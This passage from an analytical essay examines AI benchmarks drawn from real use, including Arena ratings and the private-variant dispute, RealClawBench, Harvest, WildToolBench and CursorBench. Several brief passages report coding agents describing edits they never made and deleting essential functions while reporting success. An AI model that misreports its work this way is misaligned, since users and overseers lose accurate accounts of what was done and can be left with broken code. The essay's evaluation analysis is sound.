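| Average length of the answers | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The much-quoted correlation of 0.98 comes from six models. With so few, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to nearly 1 for WB-Reward, and from about 0.37 to 0.99 for Arena-Hard. The table therefore can't show that one benchmark correlates better with Arena than the other.

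A high correlation with Arena is weak evidence that a test's tasks resemble real use. AlpacaEval correlates at 0.95 with Arena across the 14 models, even though its tasks include "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. These models ranged from very weak to very strong, so almost any sensible test would put them in roughly the right order. A high correlation is even weaker evidence that a test can help buyers, who usually choose between a few models of similar strength.

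### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

A model's raw win rate would depend on which opponents it happened to meet. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors who have not all played each other. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

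P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

where R is the rating. A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer the stronger model about 64% of the time, leaving ties aside.

Differences at the top are now much smaller than that. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology outlet, Claude Fable 5 led in early September 2026 with 1,507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes. The top ten models all scored above 1,492. By the formula, voters would prefer the first model to the tenth only about 52% of the time. Arena's overall ranking still separates strong models from weak ones but is little help in choosing among the best.

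### Why Arena votes differ from deployment

Arena's prompts come from real people, who can ask something new every day, but only from those who visit a website to compare chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers are overrepresented among the users and that the site didn't accept prompts longer than 12,000 characters, which ruled out many long documents. In a public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

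The mix also changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model removed from the site before the change keeps a rating based largely on the old mix. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, and found that retiring one of them halfway through a shift in tasks changed the order of all four.

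A vote also measures something narrower than usefulness, because visitors can pick a winner before they have run the code or sent the letter, and an answer that reads well may turn out to be wrong. In April 2025 voters' preferences put an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model in second place, but Meta had not released that version to the public. Users found that the released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on Arena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by the programmer and AI blogger Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference.

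### Private variants and selective publication

Singh and colleagues investigated whether Llama 4 was an isolated case. They combined records of about 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, a connection they disclose in the paper. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than expected.

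Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. A developer could publish one variant and keep the scores of the others secret.

This practice can raise a score even if all the variants are equally good. Each rating depends partly on luck because it is based on a limited number of votes, and the highest of several ratings is likely to be a lucky one. If the ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the highest of 10 will on average be about 1.5s above the mean, and the highest of 50 about 2.2s above it.

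The dispute is over the size of s, the spread of the variants' scores. The paper is inconsistent about its simulated gain, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and that the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That estimate implies an s of about 5 points, close to what chance alone would produce among identical models. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies an s of about 27 points, which would require voters to really prefer some variants to others.

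Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena objected that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap. They do, but a developer who can choose the better score still benefits from the noise.

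Arena's stronger argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the part of its score that came from luck fades. Arena also sees nothing wrong with the part that remains, because it thinks a test should help developers find their best model. But this assumes that the variant Arena's voters like best is also best for other users, and Llama 4 is a reason to doubt that assumption. Willison also objected that if developers can quietly withdraw dozens of weaker results, the public loses useful evidence about how well those developers are doing.

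### Unequal data and training for the test

A developer whose models appear on Arena also receives prompts that resemble the next month's test. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena replied that open models' share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper's smaller figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%.

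These data are valuable partly because users repeat prompts. Removing exact and near duplicates from 197,217 single-message conversations that Cohere received through Arena eliminated about 20% of the prompts in an average month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A live test can therefore still be contaminated, although most of each month's prompts are new.

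To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same settings and different shares of Arena conversations. They then tested them on Arena-Hard against Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge, and on MMLU, the older multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
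| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. Arena correctly pointed out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts judged by a model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much in live voting. But Arena-Hard is itself drawn from real usage, and the experiment shows that training on similar logs can greatly raise a score on such a test.

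The experiment doesn't show whether the gain is fake, because learning from what people ask is also a good way to make a chatbot more useful. MMLU is a weak check, since training a model to write better answers would not necessarily help it with multiple-choice questions. Testing the three models on open-ended requests from another product would have been more informative. If the gain had disappeared there, it would have meant that the models had mainly learned the tastes of Arena's users or of the judge.

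### How Arena's rules changed

Singh and colleagues called on Arena to publish every variant's score permanently, limit private variants (to three at a time, for example), and list every model it retires. Arena, then called LMArena, adopted some of these proposals in rules it published in May 2025. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score counted as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes. The site also promised to publish a list of retired models and release all votes behind the leaderboard.

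By April 2026, the rules also covered the Llama 4 problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says that a developer who wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Scores that include votes from before a model's release stay preliminary until enough new votes come in.

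Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version of the rules, developers can still test several private variants and get the results privately. Arena also still shares conversations with them to help them improve their models. Fresh votes address lucky scores, but developers can still choose the variant that Arena's users like best and keep the other scores private.

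Arena now also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026 and its annualised revenue had reached $100 million in June. This funding gives Arena money to improve its service, and its sales give it a reason to keep developers happy. Arena has also added an alignment leaderboard, which tracks whether models take actions that users didn't request, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. These behaviours matter after release, and users voting for the better answer can easily miss them.

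### Letting users' follow-up messages set the standard

In WildBench, two language models decided what a good answer should contain. Users often explained this themselves later in the conversation, when they complained, corrected the chatbot or asked for changes. Two projects from 2026 tried to turn these messages into grading criteria.

dos Santos, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-to-Bench*, worked with programming requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They sampled 1,000 conversations from clusters that seemed to be about code, and a language model confirmed that 545 of them were. For each one, the model combined everything the user had asked for into a single instruction, and the researchers discarded instructions that were vague or needed missing files. That left 387 tasks. The model then wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements for each task and recorded whether each item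 came from the instruction or from the user's feedback on an earlier answer.

A task's score is the share of its requirements that an answer meets. A model's score is the average over all tasks, so a task with twenty requirements counts as much as one with three. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed well with human experts (kappa of 0.71).

Only 256 of the 2,851 requirements came from user feedback, and including them did not consistently improve the benchmark's agreement with BigCodeBench, a coding test that experts wrote. The researchers attribute this to contradictory and ambiguous comments. The version without feedback still used later messages in which users added or changed requirements, so the result is evidence against using reactions such as "that didn't work", not against reading the whole conversation.

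*Conv-to-Bench* reports a rank correlation of 1.0 with BigCodeBench in some settings, but the p-values imply that it covers only six models. BigCodeBench is also an odd point of comparison for a test built from real use. Agreement with an expert-written test is the right evidence if the goal is a cheap substitute for one, but it doesn't show that the new test predicts what users will experience any better than the old one.

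In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead removed coding and mathematics, where success is usually clear, and concentrated on requests such as writing and planning. They selected 12,000 conversations of 3 to 15 turns from 4.8 million in WildChat, and had a language model extract what each user's later messages revealed about the original request. This produced 34,876 expectations, an average of 2.9 per conversation. Half of the conversations are for training and half for testing.

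One user asked for a cover letter based on a résumé and a job advertisement. Over seven further messages, the user wanted it shorter, less grandiose, more fun, then less excited, and perhaps with a joke. The user also wanted the letter to mention that they had just returned to America from China. The language model turned these messages into five expectations, including a personable tone with some humour and a smooth account of the move. A new model receives only the original request, and GPT-4o grades its letter from 1 to 5 on each expectation.

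GPT-4o did best, with an average of 2.72, while five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 2.00 and 2.69. GPT-4o graded its own answers, which could have raised its score, although its grades correlated very closely with those of human annotators in a check of 283 expectations. None of the six is a leading model today, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Even for those models, the low scores are hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues asked models to predict ten expectations from the first message alone, the best one covered only about 40% of what users later revealed. They conclude that models don't understand what users want, but some of what users wanted was impossible to know from the first message. The résumé mentioned nine years in China, so a good writer might have thought to include the move, but nothing in the request suggested a joke. Users can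 also change their minds after seeing a draft.

The selection of conversations adds another bias, because the test leaves out users who were happy with the first answer and left. Each expectation describes something that an older chatbot failed to provide, so a new model gets no credit for what the old one already did well, and could score 2.7 while satisfying most people. The test also grades only the first reply. A model that asked the applicant about tone and length before writing the letter would probably score badly, even if the user got a better letter in fewer messages.

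## Agent sessions rebuilt as checkable tasks: RealClawBench

A tester can reuse a chat request by sending its text to a new model and grading the reply. An agent's session is harder to reuse because it also depends on the user's files and the programs the agent could run. For example, a new model can't attempt a request to fix a failing script unless the tester supplies the script.

RealClawBench, which Lv and colleagues published in June 2026, rebuilds these conditions for 281 tasks. The tasks come from work sessions that an organisation's employees had with OpenClaw, an agent that searches, reads and edits files and runs commands. A program then checks what each new model did.

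### From 110,170 sessions to 281 tasks

Lv and colleagues grouped the agent's logged calls into 110,170 user sessions and narrowed them down in six steps:

| Stage | Sessions left | Share kept | What the builders removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sessions | 110,170 | | |
| Tool-using | 76,155 | 69% | Sessions in which the agent had no tools |
| Cleaned | 40,713 | 53% | Text from the software itself, such as scheduled jobs |
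| High quality | 6,995 | 17% | Requests with no clear aim, duplicates, greetings, anything containing secrets |
| Scorable | 5,260 | 75% | Failed or unclear sessions with no result that a program could check |
| Candidates | 414 | 8% | Sessions that the builders did not turn into full tasks |
| Final | 281 | 68% | Ambiguous, unstable or unrepeatable tasks |

About one in 271 tool-using sessions became a task. The table probably understates how much real work was lost because no program could grade it. The scorability step removed only a quarter of the remaining sessions, but the quality filter had already removed requests with no clear aim, which are often hard to score, and reviewers removed other ambiguous tasks at the end.

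The scorability step may also have made the test easier. It removed failed sessions that had left nothing to check, and the old agent presumably failed more often on hard requests.

### Rebuilding one session

Each task has a workspace, the folder of files the agent starts with. The builders removed private details from the original files where they could. Otherwise they reconstructed the files from harmless evidence or wrote substitutes meant to behave the same way. They also rewrote each request to make sense on its own and wrote a Python verifier for each task. Every model gets a fresh copy of the workspace, the same tools and ten minutes.

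One task asks for a script for an educational video about the chain rule, a rule of calculus used in training neural networks. The script must use Manim, a Python library for mathematical animations. The workspace contains four small files, including a storyboard. The agent must save the script at a given path and define seven scenes with names based on the storyboard. It must also set a resolution of 1280 × 720 and a white background, and include some Chinese text and a typeset formula.

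The verifier checks that the file exists, has valid syntax, imports Manim, and contains at least six of the seven scenes. It also checks the settings, the Chinese text and the formula. None of the listed checks renders the video, so a script with a wrong derivation or overlapping text could pass.

A good script could also fail because the verifier requires a standard block of code at the end of the file, which the instruction printed in the paper doesn't ask for. If the agents saw the same instruction, this task has the fault that OpenAI often found in SWE-bench Verified.

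Rewriting can change what a task measures. *RealSWE* found that most real coding requests contain little detail, while the video task specifies the scene names, the file path and the size in pixels. A model that does well on it can follow a detailed specification, but may still struggle to work out what a colleague wants from a vague one-line request.

Checking the files is still much safer than trusting the agent's own report, because agents sometimes describe edits they never made, and a judge that reads only the report can't tell. Lv and colleagues had people judge the outcomes of all 281 tasks and compared their verdicts with those of a model judge. The verdicts agreed 32% of the time when the model was given only the task, the rubric and the agent's final answer, and 82% of the time when it was also given the verifier's results and a record of what the agent had done.

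### How far a test is from real demand

Suppose someone flips a coin to choose one of two sets of tasks, draws a task from it, and tells you only the task's category. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average information, in bits, that the category gives you about which set the task came from.

Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the share of one set's tasks that would have to change category for the two mixes to match:

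TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P − Q|

Suppose one set is half bug fixes and half new files, and the other is 90% bug fixes and 10% new files. Their midpoint is 70/30, so the divergence is

½ × [0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3)] + ½ × [0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3)] ≈ 0.147 bits

The total variation is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so 40% of the tasks in one set would have to change category.

Lv and colleagues sorted the deployed sessions and each benchmark's tasks into the same categories. RealClawBench had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.146 from the deployed sessions, compared with 0.615 for SWE-bench and 0.905 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. A test drawn entirely from one category that makes up a fifth of deployed sessions would have a divergence of about 0.61, so SWE-bench's figure is unsurprising for a collection of bug reports.

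RealClawBench is by far the closest of the three, but its divergence of 0.146 is almost the same as in the example above. That implies a total variation between about 0.15 and 0.44, so at least about 15% of the tasks would have to change category to match demand. The comparison also favours RealClawBench, because its builders measured every test against demand for the agent whose logs they had used to build it, which SWE-bench's builders never tried to match.

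The paper also reports a maximum divergence of 0.0448, which looks as if it contradicts the 0.146. This figure comes from a separate check of whether the filtering changed the mix. Lv and colleagues compared the final tasks with the 76,155 tool-using sessions on four features, one at a time:

| Feature | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|
| Type of task | 0.0294 |
| Number of user messages | 0.0232 |
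| Number of tools available | 0.0448 |
| Number of tool calls | 0.0233 |

Three of these features have nothing to do with the subject of the request. The fourth uses RealClawBench's own task types instead of the list shared with other benchmarks. The choice of categories matters because merging them can lower the divergence but never raise it. If bug fixes and new files both counted as "coding", the two mixes in the worked example would have a divergence of 0.

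A divergence of 1.000, the maximum, means that the two sets share no category, but their tasks can still be realistic. Real questions from doctors would probably score close to 1.000 against a coding agent's logs and could still be an excellent test for a hospital. A model's results on the two sets may also be related, since a model that is good at one kind of task is often good at others. Even when the divergence is 0, tasks in the same category can differ greatly in difficulty.

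### Scores weighted by use

In symbols, the usage-weighted score introduced earlier is

U(m) = Σ p(c) × s(m, c)

where p(c) is category c's share of deployed sessions and s(m, c) is model m's success rate in it. Because the builders tried to keep the deployed mix, a plain average over the 281 tasks approximates this score. The two leading models compare as follows:

| Category | Share of tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
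|---|---|---|---|
| Querying data and code | 31.3% | 68.6% | 64.4% |
| Fixing code | 22.4% | 58.7% | 57.7% |
| Creating files | 20.3% | 66.1% | 70.2% |
| Building projects | 17.4% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| Running commands | 8.5% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| All tasks | 100% | 65.8% | 65.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average of the 14 models tested, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to matter. With 281 tasks, each score has a standard error of almost 3 points. Their order would also reverse if about 10 percentage points of demand moved from querying to creating files. Both companies have since released newer models.

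These averages cover three runs of each task. Opus 4.7 solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which averaged only 59.8%, solved 76.2%. These at-least-once figures matter to a user who can try again and recognise which attempt worked. The tester has a verifier for that, but the user often has to check by hand.

Failures can also differ greatly in how much they matter to a user. In one task, the agent had to stop an error message from revealing access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, and 26 of 44 attempts failed. Some failed attempts made most of the fix correctly but did not print a required confirmation. Others deleted essential functions and then reported success, which could do serious damage if nobody checked the file.

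### New tasks from later logs

Lv and colleagues also ran the same procedure on logs from a later period. Of 11,638 tool-using sessions, 3,505 remained after cleaning, 606 passed the quality filter and 512 were scorable. The procedure produced 34 new tasks. Refreshing a test this way makes contamination less likely, as with MathArena's monthly problem sets, and lets the test follow changes in what people ask for.

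RealClawBench concludes that its procedure works on new logs without being redesigned. About 14.6% of the cleaned sessions from the second period were scorable, compared with 12.9% from the first. But these rates don't reflect a large drop in the share of tool-using sessions kept after cleaning, from 53% in the first period to 30% in the second. Cleaning removes software-generated text, so the drop may mean that more of the later traffic was automatic.

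On the 34 new tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.6% and Opus 4.7 scored 61.8%. With so few tasks, the standard error of each score could be as high as 8 points, so the reversal is weak evidence of which model is better. An organisation that wanted to track its users' changing needs would have to collect new tasks for much longer.

### What the match leaves out

Lv and colleagues say their filtering preserves the "observable shape" of real use. Their evidence supports this for the four features they measured. But the filtering was more likely to remove or simplify tasks that depended on private services, passwords, graphical programs, unstable websites or files that the organisation could not release. The verifiers also favour results that a program can check, and can miss code that is insecure, badly designed or hard to maintain.

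A test can lose many such tasks without any change in the four features. Suppose that 20% of the sessions in every category depend on a private service, and that a model succeeds on 40% of those and 65% of the rest. Its true success rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 65% = 60%. If the builders remove all the sessions that depend on a private service, the mix of categories stays the same, but the model scores 65%.

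The builders could check for this by having people grade a few hundred of the discarded sessions. If the old agent did about as well on those as on the sessions that became tasks, the filtering would be much less worrying. They could also grade such work without a verifier, as K-Bench does.

Other agent benchmarks also favour work that is easy to check. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although people in both fields do most of their work on computers.

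Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to convenience, because test builders prefer clear instructions and results that are easy to verify. Usage logs alone cannot correct the imbalance. If a company's lawyers use an agent every day but no program can grade their requests, a test that requires automatic grading will still leave those requests out.

### Keeping the developer's own words

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method that engineers at Meta used to build Harvest, a test based on Meta developers' sessions with a coding assistant. Harvest avoids the problem of rewritten requests by giving the model under test the developer's original request, including internal names and unexplained references. The model works in Meta's own code.

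For each task, the builders take a code change that a developer accepted and remove it from the current version of the code. They then look for tests that pass with the change but fail without it. Tests can also fail because of a fault in Meta's systems, so they run each test three times on the code without the change and count only the last result. A model solves the task if its own change makes the tests pass.

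The five models tested on Harvest solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks, and the top three were within about a point of each other. Harvest keeps the original wording and surroundings of its tasks, but outsiders cannot repeat the test because it depends on Meta's private code. RealClawBench is somewhat less realistic so that its tasks can be released.

Harvest keeps the original wording but is still selective, with only 132 tasks drawn from tens of thousands of code changes. The filters removed vague requests, documentation, changes to a program's appearance, and sessions whose code the developers never adopted. Jha and colleagues therefore describe the scores as covering the "verified, testable slice of production work", which is probably cleaner and better specified than the rest.

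The order of the filters affected which tasks remained. When the builders ran the tests first and then judged whether each test was relevant to the change, they got 108 tasks. When they judged relevance first, they got 132 tasks from the same sessions, including 95 of the original 108, and covered more programming languages.

### WildToolBench: new tasks based on users' habits

Builders can also study usage logs to see how people behave, then write new tasks that show the same behaviour. Yu, Liu and colleagues built WildToolBench this way and presented it in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They identified three habits that make an agent's job harder: users combine several simple requests in one message, leave out information that came up earlier, and switch between giving tasks, answering questions and chatting.

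Language models wrote draft tasks from these patterns, with real requests as examples, and human experts chose the best drafts and edited them. The drafts were often too tidy. In one, a user asks about the weather in Beijing and then asks, "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" The experts changed the second question to "How about Shanghai?", which the model can interpret only by using the first question.

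The finished test has 256 conversations with four tasks each. Some tasks need one tool, some need several, some need none, and some require the model to ask for missing information. A program compares the model's tool calls with the correct ones. For tasks that need several tools, it accepts any order in which each call has the information it needs.

None of the 57 models scored above 15%, but a conversation counts as a success only if the model gets all four tasks right. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 61% of individual tasks right and 14.5% of whole conversations. The low score is mostly due to the scoring rule, since a model that gets 61% of tasks right would get all four right about 14% of the time (0.61⁴) if its mistakes were independent. On the same assumption, a model would need to get about 84% of tasks right to complete half of the conversations.

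The results on individual tasks are more informative. Gemini 2.0 Thinking was right on 95% of the tasks that needed no tool, but only 40% of those that needed several. Its accuracy fell from 78% on the first task in a conversation to 50% on the fourth, when more of the necessary information was in earlier messages. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

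Yu and colleagues conclude that users' natural behaviour is harder for these models than artificially complex tasks. The fall in accuracy over a conversation supports this, but the scores don't measure how often users would see a failure, because the benchmark balances the four kinds of task by design and includes hidden information and changes of task in every conversation. Predicting a success rate in use would require weighting the results by how often each kind of task appears in the logs.

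The scoring may also count some harmless behaviour as failure. GPT-5 completed only 5.9% of the conversations, fewer than ToolACE2-8B, a small model specialised in using tools, which completed 7.4%. Nearly a third of GPT-5's errors were redundant tool calls. The test counts both an unnecessary second look at a weather forecast and an unnecessary second payment as errors, although the first only delays the user briefly and the second could do much more harm.

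## Coding requests checked against live use: CursorBench

A test can match the mix of real requests and still rank models differently from the people who use them. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, can check for this because it has results from live use. Developers can run the agent on several companies' models. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, uses requests that its own engineers made to the agent. Cursor claims that the benchmark's rankings are closer to developers' experience than those from public tests.

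### From committed code back to the request

Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains how CursorBench gets its tasks. When an engineer commits code, saving it to the project's permanent history, a tool called Cursor Blame can trace that code to the request that led the agent to write it. The request becomes the task, and the committed code is a known solution. Many tasks come from Cursor's private code, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. The method probably misses the agent's worst failures, since a request that produced nothing usable leaves no committed code to trace.

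The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, gives the example of an engineer who complained that a job had succeeded on its second and third attempts but still ended with an error message that all three had failed. The engineer pointed the agent to 35 lines of code and the system's logs, and asked for a fix. The logs contained unrelated warnings, and nothing was wrong with the 35 lines as written. The cause was a bug in esbuild, a tool that converts new code into an older form of JavaScript. The converted code kept an earlier error and raised it again at the end.

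Other requests contain even less information. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one task is just an error trace and the word "fix", and another gives the wrong part of the program as the cause of the problem to test whether the model objects. The median CursorBench request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version.

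A vague request can have many good solutions, and tests written for one of them may reject the others, as happened on SWE-bench Verified. Cursor therefore uses agentic graders, model judges that can take several steps before reaching a verdict. Jain calls them reliable but doesn't report how often they agree with human engineers.

### How far apart the scores are

Cursor's first argument for its benchmark is that it separates leading models better than public tests do. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* allows a check:

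| Model | CursorBench 3.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |
| Composer 2 (Cursor) | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1% | 74.8% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 68.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.1% |
| GLM-5 | 42.7% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |

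The scores of the five models from OpenAI and Anthropic span 15.5 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. CursorBench therefore separated the models much more than SWE-bench Multilingual did, but only slightly more than Terminal-Bench, the other public test. A wide spread also doesn't prove that the order is right, since a grader with odd biases would produce one too.

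Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an open model, on coding tasks in an environment that closely imitates Cursor sessions. This training raised the model's score by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2 may be that much better for Cursor's users, as Cursor intended, but it may also have learned habits that Cursor's graders reward. Only live results for both models could settle this.

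### What the live comparison contains

Cursor's more important evidence is a chart comparing models' CursorBench scores with their results in live use. Jain describes the live measures only as a set of signals about the quality of the agent's output and of developers' interactions with it. Cursor looks for signals that move together and uses them to catch changes that look fine to a grader but feel worse to a developer. It also runs controlled experiments on live traffic. In one, it removed a tool that searches code by meaning and found that the tool mattered most for certain kinds of work, such as answering questions about large codebases.

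The critical essay *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* reports that the chart covers nine models. Jain doesn't name the individual signals, give a correlation, state the number of developers, or say whether Cursor assigned the models at random. If developers chose their own models, the strongest ones may have received the hardest work and looked worse than they are.

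A comparison of nine models would leave a lot of uncertainty even if Cursor published everything. If CursorBench had a correlation of 0.9 with the live results, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.98, so a public test with a correlation of 0.7 might be just as good. Cursor's claim is plausible because the test uses the same product and the same kind of request as live use, but little published evidence supports it.

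The tasks also come from Cursor's engineers, a narrower group than the users behind the live results. These engineers build AI tools for a living and may use the agent very differently from most customers. According to Tech Times' *Cursor's 18-Month Data Shows Vibe Coding's Real State* (2026), the top 1% of users produce 46 times as much code as the median user.

### Current scores

By December 1, 2026, Cursor had moved to CursorBench 4.1. Each model appears at several effort settings, which control how much work it does before it finishes. These are some of the models at their best setting:

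| Model and setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 61.5% | $8.52 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

A model's setting can affect its score more than the choice of model does. Gemini 4 Neon scores 45.5% at its lowest setting, 20 percentage points below its best score. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful, but its leaderboard doesn't show margins of error or the number of tasks.

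The table has no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.6, though OpenAI has since released several GPT-6 models. One likely reason is that OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from Cursor's managed service (IDC, 2026). A company that tests models inside its own product may be unable to rank the ones it can't offer.

Epoch AI also lists CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor, so its figures are not an independent check.

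### A seller that ranks its own models

In an article promoting Claude Fable 5, Anthropic calls Cursor an unusually neutral judge because it supports every major model alongside its own. That argument is weaker now that SpaceX owns Cursor, which trains the Grok models jointly with SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase in August 2026, according to Verdict.

This partnership has already compromised one CursorBench result. Cursor disclosed that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on the benchmark. Keeping tasks private stops other companies from training on them, but the benchmark's owner can still compromise the results by mistake.

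However, the recent scores don't suggest that Cursor favours its own models. Grok 4.7 is 16.8 points behind the leader, and Composer 2.5 scored only 27.7% on Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.0. Outsiders still can't verify the scores, because they can't run the test themselves.

### What each new version costs

Cursor released five versions of the test, from 3.0 to 4.1, within nine months. The table shows how the same models scored on different versions, with each model at its highest setting. The figures for version 3.2 come from a post that Elon Musk shared, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). The other figures come from Cursor's technical report and leaderboards, including the one from June 2026.

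| Model | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 52.2% | | | |
| Composer 2.5 | | 63.2% | | 27.7% | |
| Grok 4.6 | | | 70.8% | 41.4% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | | 70.0% | 46.6% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 67.2% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | | 57.8% | 58.1% |

Cursor had good reasons to change the test. Developers were giving agents larger jobs, and the number of lines in a typical proposed code change rose 2.5-fold in a year, according to Tech Times. Version 3.1 added planning, code review and questions about existing code, and version 4.0 added longer jobs. The new tasks also separated models that had been nearly tied. Grok 4.6 led Opus 5 by 0.8 points on version 3.2, when Musk announced that Grok was in first place. On version 4.0, Grok 4.6 trailed Opus 5 by 5.2 points.

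But scores from different dates are no longer comparable. The best score was 72.9% in June and 65.4% in December, which doesn't show whether models improved. Subtracting a constant would not make the scores comparable, because the move from version 3.2 to 4.0 lowered Opus 5's score by about 23 points and Grok 4.6's by about 29. Scores can also shift within a version. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) notes that Cursor attributes part of Claude Fable 5.2's score on version 4.0 to improved prompts and a better harness.

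Running every old model on the new tasks would restore the comparison, but at the listed average costs, running all 53 combinations of model and setting in the 4.1 table once would cost about $282 per task, or $28,000 per 100 tasks. The 4.0 table had 81 combinations, so many older results have no counterpart in the new one. Terminal-Bench marks such breaks explicitly by changing the first part of its version number, which means that testers must run the models again.

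Writing new tasks by hand takes far more work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 coding tasks that took about 40 hours each, or 6,000 in total, an effort few companies could repeat every few months.

### REAP: refreshing a test automatically

Meta's REAP, the method behind the Harvest benchmark, builds tasks from production coding sessions without manual labels. Jha and colleagues had little choice but to refresh the benchmark, because Meta's developers share one enormous codebase and some of the tools needed to run old versions of it expire within 30 days to a year. As the codebase evolves, it also becomes harder to remove an old change cleanly and ask a model to redo it.

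Tests can't score some requests, such as a request to explain code. REAP filters these out automatically by having a language model sort each developer's first message into one of 17 types. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the model's decisions and agreed with 87. They had agreed with each other on 85 before discussing their differences. The model wrongly dropped ten requests and wrongly kept three, so its mistakes mostly made the benchmark smaller.

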